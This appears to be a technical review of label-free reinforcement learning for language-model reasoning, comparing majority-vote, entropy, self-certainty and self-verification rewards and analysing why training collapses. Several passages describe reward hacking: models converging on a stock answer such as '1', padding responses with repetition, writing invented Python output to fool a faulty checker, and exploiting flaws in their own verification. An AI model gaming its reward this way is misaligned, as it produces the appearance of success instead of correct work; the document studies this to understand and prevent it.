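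The starting model seems to matter a great deal. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several models with majority votes on 1,024 mathematics or science problems. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose pretraining included an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text, improved over the long run. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps as its responses converged on a single output.

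Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained nothing from majority-vote training on mathematics, so Rahman and colleagues tried preparing the base version of the same model first. They continued its pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematics and fine-tuned it on worked reasoning. Majority-vote training then raised its accuracy on held-out tests, but not when the fine-tuning examples contained only final solutions without the reasoning. They conclude that preparation before reinforcement learning largely determines the outcome. This is plausible for majority voting, since the vote can only pick from answers the model already produces.

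### Signs of collapse without labels

The jump in pseudo-reward is the most obvious warning in the DAPO run. A model seldom becomes much better at mathematics within a few steps, so a sudden rise in agreement among its answers is a reason to read them. Reading a handful would have been enough to spot the problem.

The KL divergence is less dependable. It jumped in SRT's DAPO run but stayed low overall in Ye and colleagues' majority-vote runs, because the change was concentrated in a few answer tokens. If the original model gave "1" a probability of 0.02 and the trained model gives it nearly 1, the divergence on that token is about 2.9, using the estimate from *DeepSeekMath*. Averaged over a 600-token response in which nothing else has changed, it is 0.005, too small to notice on a graph. At the coefficient of 0.005 that they used, the total penalty for the change is about 0.015, against a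 reward of up to 1 for agreeing with the majority, which helps to explain why the penalty didn't stop the collapse. Measuring the divergence on the answer tokens alone would have shown the problem.

A better check is to compare final answers across different problems. Ye and colleagues counted the distinct answers during training and found that the number fell steadily towards one under majority voting but stayed much higher with gold rewards. Agreement among rollouts for one problem can be a good sign, but agreement across unrelated problems almost never is, at least when answers can be any number. On yes-or-no or four-option questions, many answers coincide anyway, so the check is much less sensitive.

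Rahman and colleagues recommend watching for the point where the training reward stops rising. In their experiments with gold rewards on eight problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 99% of its maximum reward after 55 steps and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after 302, and the slower model improved far more on new problems. A reward that levels off early is a bad sign, but confirming that accuracy has stalled requires labelled test questions.

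None of these signals catches a model that settles on a different wrong answer for each question, since its answers remain varied across problems.

### Stopping early and choosing easy problems

SRT's developers tried several ways to avoid collapse, including taking labels from a fixed checkpoint. The simplest was to stop training before the collapse. They held out 1% of DAPO, or roughly 170 problems, and used the answers to track accuracy during training. Accuracy peaked at about the same step on all the held-out sets, so this small validation set was enough to find a checkpoint close to the best on the others.

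Early stopping works, but it uses labels, and someone with 170 labelled problems could also train on them directly. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with gold rewards on eight problems, and its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 29.7 points before the reward levelled off. At that step, a run on 2,048 problems was no more accurate. The eight problems came from a pool they had filtered to suit the model, so the result may not hold for other sets of eight. Still, SRT with early stopping should be compared with gold-reward training on the validation set, rather than with no training.

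The other remedy is to train only on the easiest third of DAPO. The developers ranked the problems either by how often the original model solved them, which requires the answer key, or by the share of rollouts that gave the majority answer, which does not. Training on either selection ran for three passes without collapsing and brought accuracy close to that of gold-reward training on all of DAPO. A Qwen3-14B-Base run on the same problems was also stable, although they were chosen using Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses.

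Vote share is a sensible filter because, as *RESTRAIN* found, large majorities are more often right than small ones. But better labels may not be the main reason for the stability. On the easy third, the pseudo-reward climbed quickly and settled at around 0.9, so the model had little to gain by making its answers agree more. The developers suggest this is why it didn't learn to exploit the reward, though they accept that it might with longer training. The easy third is also smaller than the full set, which they say makes training more stable. A run on a random third of DAPO would help to separate the effect of easier questions from that of a smaller set.

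The method is limited because it keeps the problems on which the model's answers already mostly agree and drops the hard ones, where new ability would be most useful.

### Training on the test questions

SRT was also tested in TTRL's setting, where the model trains on the unlabelled test questions. Majority-vote accuracy (maj@32) showed noticeable but small gains over its level before training, and the gains were larger on the bigger test sets.

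Zuo and colleagues claim more for TTRL. They report that the trained model's single responses beat the initial model's majority vote, and that voting after training raised the score further. However, their headline gains compare single responses before and after training.

The two sets of results can be reconciled. TTRL's lead over the initial vote was large on MATH-500 but tiny on AIME, which fits SRT's finding that larger test sets gain more. SRT's comparison is more useful to someone with 30 hard questions and no answers. Voting among 32 responses per question takes 960 solutions, whereas TTRL's AIME run generated 153,600.

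SRT didn't collapse when trained on AIME 2024. For nearly every question, the model ended up giving the same answer each time, but accuracy stayed high. The developers think this is because the dataset has so few questions that the model soon answers all of them consistently, after which the reward provides no further learning signal.

That stability helps only if the model settles on correct answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a run with a weaker model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the 30 questions of AIME 2025. The majority answers were almost all wrong from the start, yet the share of rollouts that gave the majority answer rose towards 100%, and avg@32 fell to zero.

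Ye and colleagues found a less extreme case with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Across five mathematics benchmarks, test-time training on majority votes raised average single-response accuracy from 27.6% to 33.2%, but the share of questions with at least one correct response in a small sample fell from 46.3% to 37.0%. On AIME 2024, the model answered seven questions correctly at least once in 16 responses before training. After training, it did so on only two questions, which it answered correctly every time.

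## What limits the gains: a comparison of five self-generated rewards

TTRL and SRT both reward agreement among rollouts, and both tend to produce a model that gives the same answer every time. He et al. argue that any reward based on the model's own outputs has this effect. Training makes the model more certain of the answers it already favoured, which helps when those answers are right and hurts when they are wrong. They derive this for majority voting, compare five rewards on one model, and conclude that such rewards can't support training at large scale. Zuo, first author on the TTRL paper, also led this project, so the criticism comes partly from TTRL's developers.

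### What one update does to the vote

The derivation starts from the usual objective with a KL penalty. For a prompt $x$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from a reference policy. If the reward stays fixed, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

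Under majority voting, responses with the majority answer gain a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, and all others keep a factor of 1. Let $p$ be the total probability of the majority answer before the update and $p'$ its probability afterwards. The rescaling cancels out of the odds, which leaves

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta} \, \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, each full step multiplies the odds by about 2.72. A majority share of 0.40 has odds of 0.67. The first step raises the odds to 1.81, which is a share of 0.64, and the next two raise the share to 0.83 and 0.93. The calculation is the same whether or not the majority answer is correct.

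The steps accumulate only because He and colleagues use the current policy as the reference each time. If the reference were always the original model, as in the standard KL penalty, the optimum in this example would stay at 0.64 however long training went on. The choice of reference matters less at realistic penalty strengths. At $\beta = 0.005$, the value they used to test the penalty, $e^{1/\beta}$ is $e^{200}$, so the optimum is practically 1 with either reference. Their default runs have no KL penalty, and in those runs $\beta$ is best understood as a measure of step size, where a smaller $\beta$ means a larger step.

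### The convergence theorem

A real update moves only part of the way to the optimum. The theorem covers a long series of such updates, assuming that the majority answer never changes and that its share rises at every step. The share then converges to 1, and the remaining gap shrinks by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per step. In the limit, the policy gives only the initial majority answer, but the different solutions leading to that answer keep their original proportions.

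These assumptions aren't strong enough. A share that goes from 0.40 to 0.50, 0.55 and 0.575, halving its distance to 0.60 each time, rises at every step but never passes 0.60. The proof in the appendix relies on a stronger assumption, that every update covers at least a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the distance to the optimum. The share does then converge to 1, but the speed depends on $\eta$. Near the end, each step multiplies the gap by

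$$1 - \eta\left(1 - e^{-1/\beta}\right)$$

With $\beta = 1$, this factor is 0.37 for full steps and 0.94 for steps that cover a tenth of the distance. So the stated rate applies only to full steps, and even full steps reach it gradually. In the example above, the gap shrinks from 0.60 to 0.36, then 0.17, then 0.07, by factors of 0.59, 0.47 and 0.41. The proof treats the final rate as an upper bound on these factors, but it is a lower bound. The mistake is easy to repair and doesn't affect the limit.

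To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answer never changed. Its share started between 7% and 15%, rose at each of the first ten steps, and exceeded 98% after 50 steps.

This test was more favourable than their other experiments, which mostly use eight rollouts. On one of the four problems, the most common answer has a share of 12.7%, so eight rollouts would miss it completely about a third of the time and another answer would win the vote. Training on one problem at a time also removes any influence from other problems.

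Although the paper doesn't say so, the theorem implies that if the majority answers never changed, a fully trained model would be exactly as accurate on its training problems as its initial majority vote. But TTRL's Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better than its initial majority vote on MATH-500, and SRT's model ended up answering "1" to everything on DAPO, so the majority answer must have changed on many problems in both cases. The theorem explains why a model becomes consistent, but not why accuracy collapses.

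Taking a majority vote over more responses from the original model wouldn't have matched TTRL either. According to He and colleagues, the majority answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before TTRL was right 49.2% of the time with 32 responses and only 50.8% with 1,024, compared with 68.1% for a single response after TTRL. They say the test was AIME 2024, but Zuo and colleagues reported the 68.1% score for AMC, so the test was probably AMC.

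In another experiment, they sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 problems, fixed the rewards according to the initial votes, and made 1,024 updates without sampling again. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, and accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC fell to zero. They present this as confirmation that the policy can reach the theoretical optimum, but the theorem concerns only the training problems, so it doesn't describe the damage on these benchmarks. A gradual deterioration of the votes can't have caused that damage, because the labels were fixed throughout.

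### Five rewards and how they fail

For the main comparison, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with each of five rewards, tuning the settings separately for each. One pass through the data takes roughly 270 steps of 64 problems. In the table, $T$ is the number of tokens in a response, $p_t$ is the model's probability distribution over the next token at position $t$, and $p_t(y_t)$ is the probability of the token it wrote. $H$ is entropy and $U$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

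| Reward | Formula | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if the answer matches the most common one, otherwise 0 | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}(U \parallel p_t)$ | Slow decline |
| Token-level entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$ | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$ | Repetition |
| Sequence probability | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ | Very short answers |

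Majority voting at first matched or exceeded training on gold rewards on all three contests. Accuracy then fell while agreement among the rollouts kept rising. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, reports that reward accuracy in one such run fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps.

Sequence probability is the product of the token probabilities, so every extra token lowers it. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a reward of 0.35, and a hundred give 0.00003. The model learned to write very little, which leaves no room for reasoning. He et al. suggest that correcting for length would reduce this bias.

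But the two entropy rewards already average over length, and they failed in the opposite way, by rewarding repetition. Once a model has repeated a phrase a few times, the next repetition is almost certain, so each repeated token scores close to the maximum of zero. If a 200-token solution has an average log-probability of −0.30, adding 800 tokens of repetition at −0.01 each raises the average to −0.07, so the same solution gets a much better reward with filler at the end. Both entropy rewards unsurprisingly led to this behaviour, because they measure the same quantity with different amounts of noise. At any position, the expected value of $-\log p_t(y_t)$ over the tokens the model might write is the entropy $H(p_t)$.

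Self-certainty was much more stable, but it improved the model very little. It averages log-probabilities over the entire vocabulary, with equal weight on each token. The model can therefore raise its score by making thousands of unlikely tokens even less likely, which hardly changes what it writes. This may explain both the stability and the small gains. The stability may not last, since Gupta and Joshi report that self-certainty collapsed in longer runs.

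He and colleagues try to explain all these failures with a single theory. They argue that, apart from self-certainty, these rewards always give a higher score to a response the model considers more probable, so training reinforces itself. This is true of sequence probability but not of rewards averaged over length. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a total probability of about 0.001, some 37 times that of a hundred tokens at 0.9 each. Yet the average log-probability is −0.69 for the short response and −0.11 for the long one, so the less probable response gets the higher reward. Repetitive responses score well because of this difference. He and colleagues describe their argument as a proof sketch, and it explains what the rewards have in common better than it predicts how each will fail.

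A reward based on final answers is harder to exploit than one based on token probabilities. Under majority voting, repeating text or omitting reasoning doesn't increase the reward unless it also changes the answer. A model can still exploit majority voting by giving the same stock answer to every question, but in these runs it took longer to learn to do this.

### Settings that delay collapse

He and colleagues varied four training settings to see whether better tuning could prevent collapse. Under majority voting, the number of rollouts and the mini-batch size mattered most.

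More rollouts per problem make the majority vote more reliable, but they also made the model collapse sooner. With 32 rollouts it collapsed within 180 steps, with 16 it collapsed within 220, and with eight or fewer it remained stable for the full pass through the data. The paper's explanation is that a larger vote strengthens the push towards the majority answer. Another possibility is that the majority answer in a small vote often changes between steps, which slows the model's convergence on any one answer.

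The mini-batch size determines how many updates the model makes before it samples again. With mini-batches of one problem, each set of 64 problems produces 64 updates, and the later ones use votes from an outdated policy. The model collapsed within 20 steps at this setting. A single update per set was the most stable.

They chose a sampling temperature of 1.0 because the model settled too early at 0.6 or 0.8, while at 1.2 it stayed stable for longer but reached a lower peak. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 postponed collapse by only about 40 steps. They conclude that the penalty isn't worth the memory it uses, but they report only this coefficient, which was too weak to prevent a model from becoming almost completely certain. The result is little evidence of how a penalty ten or a hundred times stronger would perform, though a stronger penalty would also limit the gains.

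Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed after about 1,000 training steps, or four passes through DAPO. This is the paper's best evidence that tuning only changes when collapse happens, although it comes from a single small model.

### Training on one problem at a time

To see what happens to individual answers, He and colleagues picked 25 MATH-500 problems at random and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each for 100 passes. The reward was trajectory-level entropy, which involves no vote. They checked whether the model's greedy answer was correct before training and again afterward.

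The model's answer changed from wrong to right on only two of the 25 problems, and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its original answer, whether right or wrong. The paper describes this as amplification rather than correction.

A model's greedy answer is only one indication of what it favours, and the three exceptions show that training can change it when other high-confidence responses give a different answer. On the two problems that improved, the greedy answer was wrong at first, but the highest-reward rollout was usually correct. On the problem that got worse, the highest-reward rollout alternated between right and wrong.

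Training on one problem can also change the model's answers to others. In a further experiment, the model was trained separately on each of six problems for which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong. It kept its mistakes on those problems, but its greedy answers to two problems it had never trained on changed from wrong to right.

This shows that training on errors can fix answers to other problems, but not how often it does. The two test problems were the same two that had gone from wrong to right in the earlier runs, so the model was already close to solving them. A fair estimate of the net effect would also need problems the model initially solved, to count how many it then got wrong.

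### Small training sets

SRT's model stayed stable on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 but collapsed on the 17,000 problems of DAPO. Those datasets differ in difficulty as well as size. To isolate the effect of size, He et al. drew random subsets of DAPO with 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems. Every majority-vote run lasted 600 steps with 32 problems per step, so the total amount of training was the same.

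Training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while every set of 512 or more led to collapse. When the three smallest sizes were repeated with three random seeds, every run on 512 problems collapsed and no run on 32 did. Repetition can't cause the collapse, because the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only about once in the largest.

They explain this as local overfitting, in which a model trained on a small set memorises answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. In support, they report a KL divergence from the original model of 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems, and about twice that on 512. The evidence is fairly weak. They measured the divergence on the training problems, so it doesn't show how much the model changed on others. A factor of two is also a small difference between a healthy model and a collapsed one, although a stock answer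 can take over while the average divergence remains low.

A simpler explanation is the one the SRT paper gives for its stable run on AIME. In the 32-problem run, the rollouts quickly came to agree on nearly every problem, so most of the 600 steps would have changed the model very little. With thousands of problems, the model keeps getting questions on which its answers still vary widely, and a stock answer has more chances to become the majority answer.

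Whether training collapses depends on more than the number of problems. SRT's easy third of DAPO contained more than 5,000 problems and stayed stable for three passes, so the threshold between 128 and 512 applies to random DAPO problems and this model. He et al. also found that training collapsed on two larger datasets, of 40,000 and 56,000 problems, but not on the smaller MATH and DAPO sets. But each of those runs made one pass through its dataset, so training on the larger sets also took many more steps.

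They recommend these rewards mainly for test-time training, where the question set is naturally small. On the 40 questions of AMC 2023, Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved and then levelled off, and its AIME 2024 score also rose. In a run on all of DAPO with the same batch size, performance rose and then fell. Small sets prevent a stock answer from spreading across questions, but a model can still settle on a different wrong answer to each question, as happened in the AIME 2025 run where accuracy fell to zero.

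The most surprising run tested that situation. He et al. chose 32 DAPO problems on which the majority answer among 64 responses was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. At most two of the 32 labels were correct at any step during training, and none were after 100 steps. The model's confidence in its wrong answers rose steadily, yet its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC also rose.

The improvement was small. Over 200 steps, the AIME score stayed between roughly 4% and 6%, and the AMC score between 33% and 38%. An untuned base model could gain that much by learning to end its responses with a readable answer, which accounted for part of TTRL's gain on MATH-500. Another possible explanation is Wilson and colleagues' argument that wrong labels partly cancel out. Still, the run shows that label accuracy on the training set is a poor guide to performance on other problems.

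### Predicting which models will improve

Models differ greatly in how long they can train on their own majority votes. He et al. use this difference to estimate how much a model would gain from ordinary training with an answer key. Their measure, the Model Collapse Step, is the point in a majority-vote run when reward accuracy falls below 1%. By then, nearly every reward is wrong because most of the model's sampled answers agree on an incorrect answer and receive full reward for it.

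They compared this number with the improvement on AIME 2024 after one pass through DAPO with gold rewards. They also tested a simpler predictor that needs no training, namely the share of AIME questions a model solves at least once in 256 attempts, minus its single-response accuracy. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Model | Collapse step | Gain from gold rewards | Gain from 256 attempts |
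|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.4 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 4.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.1 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.1 | 56.7 |

Ranking the models by collapse step gives the same order as ranking them by gain, apart from a tie in the gains. The simpler predictor does slightly worse, mainly because it ranks Qwen2.5-7B first. The correlation is promising, but seven models, five of them from the Qwen family, are too few to establish a rule.

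The main attraction is the saving in compute. Models collapse much sooner when each mini-batch contains one problem, and all seven together needed only 662 steps. He and colleagues estimate that this takes 1.19 billion tokens, 5.6 times fewer than the 6.66 billion needed to train all seven on gold rewards. The faster version is also less precise. The first three models collapsed after 14, 19 and 22 steps, which is too close to rank them confidently, whereas in the slower version the first three collapsed at steps ranging from 34 to 160.

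He and colleagues describe the method as label-free, and the training itself is. But finding the collapse step requires the answer key, because reward accuracy is measured against gold rewards. Someone without the key could look for the step at which the model starts giving the same answer to different problems, but He and colleagues don't test whether this would predict the gains equally well. The 1% threshold also depends on the dataset. On the MATH problems in Ye and colleagues' run, a model that always answered "1" was right 2.4% of the time, so its reward accuracy would stay above the threshold.

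Collapse steps can only be compared between models trained in the same way, since Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed after 280 steps here and after about 1,000 in the most stable setting. The order in which models collapse can also change. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed before Qwen2.5-1.5B in the table, but in a separate comparison in the same paper it remained stable while Qwen2.5-1.5B reached complete agreement by step 180. Rahman and colleagues also found Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B unusually resistant to collapse.

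Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning had a clearer effect. Reward accuracy stayed above 0.8 throughout training for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on worked reasoning, but fell to nearly zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Fine-tuning also delayed, but didn't prevent, collapse in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Whether these rewards can scale

He and colleagues conclude that rewards from a model's own outputs "cannot scale indefinitely to create new capabilities", because they can only draw on what the model already knows. Their conclusion is milder in the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, where they report avoiding collapse on small, specialised training sets and recommend combining these rewards with outside signals.

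The experiments support a narrower claim, that nearly every setting tested on DAPO eventually led to a decline, regardless of the reward. Most of the runs used one model with 1.7 billion parameters, none used a model larger than 8 billion, and all the training was on mathematics except for Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Gupta and Joshi find a similarly narrow range of models across the field. Of the 46 studies they reviewed that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, and few went beyond 32 billion parameters.

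It isn't clear how model size affects stability. He et al. write that smaller models are consistently more stable, because Qwen3-1.7B-Base lasted longer before collapsing than the 4B version, and a 3B Llama-based model lasted longer than an 8B one. But their collapse-step results also show Qwen3-8B-Base lasting longer than Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In the SRT experiments, Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO, so collapse isn't confined to very small models.

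A much stronger model would probably stay stable on DAPO for longer, since its sampled answers would already agree on the correct solution to most of the problems. But its developers would have little reason to train it on DAPO, and would instead choose problems it can't yet solve reliably, where the majority answer is again a poor reward signal. Stronger models are therefore likely to reach the same limit on harder problems.

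A small amount of outside information may be enough to overcome it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose the same number at random.

### Self-verification on Countdown

He and colleagues see more promise in tasks where an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Their example is Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Making 16 from 3, 5 and 8 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that (5 − 3) × 8 = 16 and that it uses each number once.

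They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 such puzzles. For each puzzle, the model wrote an expression and then, when given a separate prompt, judged whether the expression was valid and reached the target. Its verdict determined the reward. For comparison, they also trained the same models using trajectory-level entropy as the reward, and using gold rewards from a program that evaluates the expression.

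Self-verification led to much higher accuracy than the entropy reward for both models. Reward accuracy fell around step 200, as the policy began to exploit mistakes in its own checking, but recovered and settled above 0.5. True accuracy rose throughout. With majority voting, by contrast, a fall in reward accuracy usually marked the start of a permanent decline.

The result depended on how well the model could follow the checking instructions. Qwen3-1.7B-Base succeeded with a detailed prompt that told it not to look for its own solution, but failed with a shorter prompt. The instruction-tuned version worked with both prompts, starting above 60% accuracy and finishing above 80%.

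He et al. class self-verification as an external reward, alongside running code or checking a formal proof. That is misleading, because the model under training judges the answers itself, without a calculator. Self-verification fits the same definition of a pseudo-reward as voting and confidence. Its success is therefore evidence against the claim that self-generated rewards in general cannot scale, and suggests that scaling depends on whether the model judges answers better than it produces them.

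The argument that external checks stay reliable as the model improves holds for a program that evaluates arithmetic, but not necessarily for a model's own judgments, because more capable models make more convincing mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

The Countdown runs may also have been too short to show a collapse. They lasted about 600 steps, whereas the most stable majority-vote run on DAPO took 1,000 to collapse. The baseline was easy to beat, since trajectory-level entropy was one of the weaker rewards in the earlier comparison. There was no majority-vote run on Countdown, where voting would be awkward because many different expressions can reach the same target and the correct ones might split the vote.

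## Why wrong votes can still improve the model

The convergence theorem of He and colleagues treats each prompt separately, which implies that a trained model can at best match its initial majority vote. TTRL beat that vote by a wide margin on MATH-500. Wilson and colleagues explain this gain through the update from a whole batch. The same parameters produce every answer, so a prompt's output changes mainly because of the other prompts in the batch. Many wrong labels then do little harm, provided they push the parameters in unrelated directions.

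### Comparing the two updates

A response's gradient lists, for each of the model's parameters, the rate at which the response's log-probability rises as that parameter increases. Moving the parameters a little way in the gradient's direction makes the response more probable. GRPO multiplies each response's gradient by the response's advantage and adds up the results over the batch.

The reward affects this sum only through the advantages. Wilson and colleagues could therefore store each response's gradient once, compressed to 65,536 numbers, and compute the update that any reward would have produced from the same responses. The vote and the answer key give identical rewards whenever the majority answer is right, so only prompts with a wrong majority make the two updates differ.

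The cosine of the angle between two updates measures how well they agree. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Gold updates from different prompts are far from parallel, because most of a prompt's gradient is specific to that prompt. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the prompts into two random halves and compute the cosine between the gold updates from each half. They call this the split-half ceiling, the agreement expected from a label source as good as the answer key. They then compare the vote update from one half with the gold update from the other.

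A noisier update scores lower on this test even if it points the right way on average. To correct for this, let $X$ be the cosine between vote and gold across the two halves, $Y$ the ceiling, and $Z$ the cosine between two vote updates. The noise-corrected cosine is

$$c_\infty = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

and estimates the agreement between the two updates if the supply of prompts were unlimited. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, $X$ is 0.399, $Y$ is 0.438 and $Z$ is 0.362, which gives about 1.00. (The paper lists 1.013, a discrepancy too small to matter.) The estimate can exceed 1 through sampling error, although a true cosine cannot.

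| Model | Prompts | Vote and gold | Gold and gold (ceiling) | Noise-corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 164 | 0.600 | 0.606 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 636 | 0.834 | 0.842 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 151 | 0.818 | 0.799 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 247 | 0.360 | 0.371 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 208 | 0.399 | 0.438 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

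All five intervals include 1, but some are wide. A cosine of 0.921 corresponds to an angle of 23°, so the Llama results don't rule out a substantial difference in direction. The interval for Qwen3-1.7B-Base is much narrower, with a lower limit equivalent to 9°. Before the noise correction, the vote is measurably below the ceiling on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and above it on Qwen2.5-7B.

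GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives weak majorities extra weight. These comparisons leave it out, but including it changed the corrected cosine by at most 0.01.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

The vote update can differ from the gold update in length and in direction. Wilson and colleagues separate the two by writing

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp$$

where $E_\perp$ is at right angles to the gold update. Shrinkage, $\beta$, is the share of the gold update that the vote fails to deliver, and it acts much like a lower learning rate. Misdirection, $R_\perp$, is the length of $E_\perp$ divided by the length of the gold update. Only misdirection turns the update away from the gold direction.

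Suppose a batch has 100 prompts, and each prompt's gold gradient is one unit long and points east. The gold update is then 100 units east. The vote is wrong on 40 prompts, and each wrong vote adds an error of 3 units, pointing north or south at random. Most of the errors cancel, typically leaving about $3\sqrt{40}$, or 19 units, so the angle between the vote update and the gold update is about 11°. With 10,000 prompts and 4,000 wrong votes, the remaining error is about 190 units against a gold update of 10,000, and the angle falls to about 1°.

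If every error points north instead, the errors add up to 120 units in the small batch and 12,000 in the large one. The angle is 50° in both, so a larger batch doesn't help. If each wrong vote also reduces the eastward total by half a unit, the total in the small batch falls from 100 to 80, a shrinkage of 0.2.

The general result has the same form. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of prompts with a wrong majority, $B$ the batch size, and $s_e$ and $s_g$ the typical lengths of the sideways errors and of the gold gradients. Their coherence, $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$, is the average alignment between different prompts, and is 0 when the directions are unrelated. Then

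$$R_\perp^2 = \frac{\varepsilon\, s_e^2\,\left[1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e\right]}{s_g^2\,\left[1+(B-1)\rho_g\right]}$$

If the errors are unrelated, $\rho_e$ is 0 and only the denominator grows with the batch, so misdirection tends to zero however often the vote is wrong. If $\rho_e$ is positive, misdirection approaches $\varepsilon (s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$ as the batch grows, so a larger batch cannot eliminate it.

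The argument depends on how coherent the errors of real models are. For Qwen3-4B-Base before training, the average cosine between the gold gradients of two prompts was 0.022 where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. For the vote's errors it was 0.0004 and 0.0002, about as low as for a random reward (0.0003 and 0.0007). Even an average cosine of 0.022 makes the sum of 150 gradients about twice as long as it would be if their directions were unrelated.

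Real batches are finite, so wrong votes still change the direction of the update somewhat. On the 164 prompts in this model's first batch, the vote update was 22° away from the gold update. After 20 steps of training on votes, the angle on a new batch was 14°.

### Random and shared errors

Wilson and colleagues corrupted gold rewards in two ways, using the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to separate the effect of how often errors occur from the effect of how they are structured. One method flipped each reward at random with a fixed probability. The other flipped about the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, so every error favoured shorter responses.

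| Reward | Wrong rewards | Noise-corrected cosine with gold |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips, 10% | 9.8% | 1.003 |
| Random flips, 20% | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Random flips, 30% | 30.8% | 1.036 |
| Flips by length, 10% | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| Flips by length, 20% | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Flips by length, 30% | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Match with one randomly chosen rollout | 18.9% | 0.961 |
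| Learned reward model | – | 0.982 |

Randomly flipping rewards shortens the expected update but doesn't change its direction. At a flip rate of 30%, a correct response earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one 0.3. The gap is 0.4 instead of 1, so the expected update is 40% as long as the gold update. Flipping the same share of rewards based on response length turns the update slightly away from the gold direction.

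Shared errors in a reward are harmful when they point in a different direction from the gold update, so coherence alone doesn't predict how much harm a reward does. The learned reward model's errors were more coherent than those of the length-based flips, yet its update stayed close to the gold direction. Most of its shared error must therefore lie along that direction, where it changes only the size of the step.

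Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion from training results. Across the 58 studies they reviewed, the structure of reward errors mattered more than their rate. Random errors mostly slowed learning, but models sometimes stopped improving or collapsed when they could learn to trigger rewards with wrong responses.

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested random errors by reversing the rewards of every rollout for a random 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, against 75.85% with clean rewards. At 50%, where the flips cancel the signal, training failed.

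The small gap between 72% and 76% is less impressive than it looks. The model started at about 5% in this set-up, but Zuo and colleagues measured 60.5% for it on the same test. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from giving readable answers. When the model was rewarded for stock phrases such as "First I need to", with no check of the answer, its score still peaked at 70.21%.

In a contrasting example, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) used a deliberately faulty checker for arithmetic problems. It accepted any response containing the word "python". Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. The model had learned to write Python-like code followed by invented output. When the checker instead accepted any response containing "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, because the model could add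 that word and still solve the problem.

Two other tests by Egashira and colleagues show that a checker's initial error rate can be misleading. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced a worse model. Another checker rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them, but Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to answer in Chinese and then improved.

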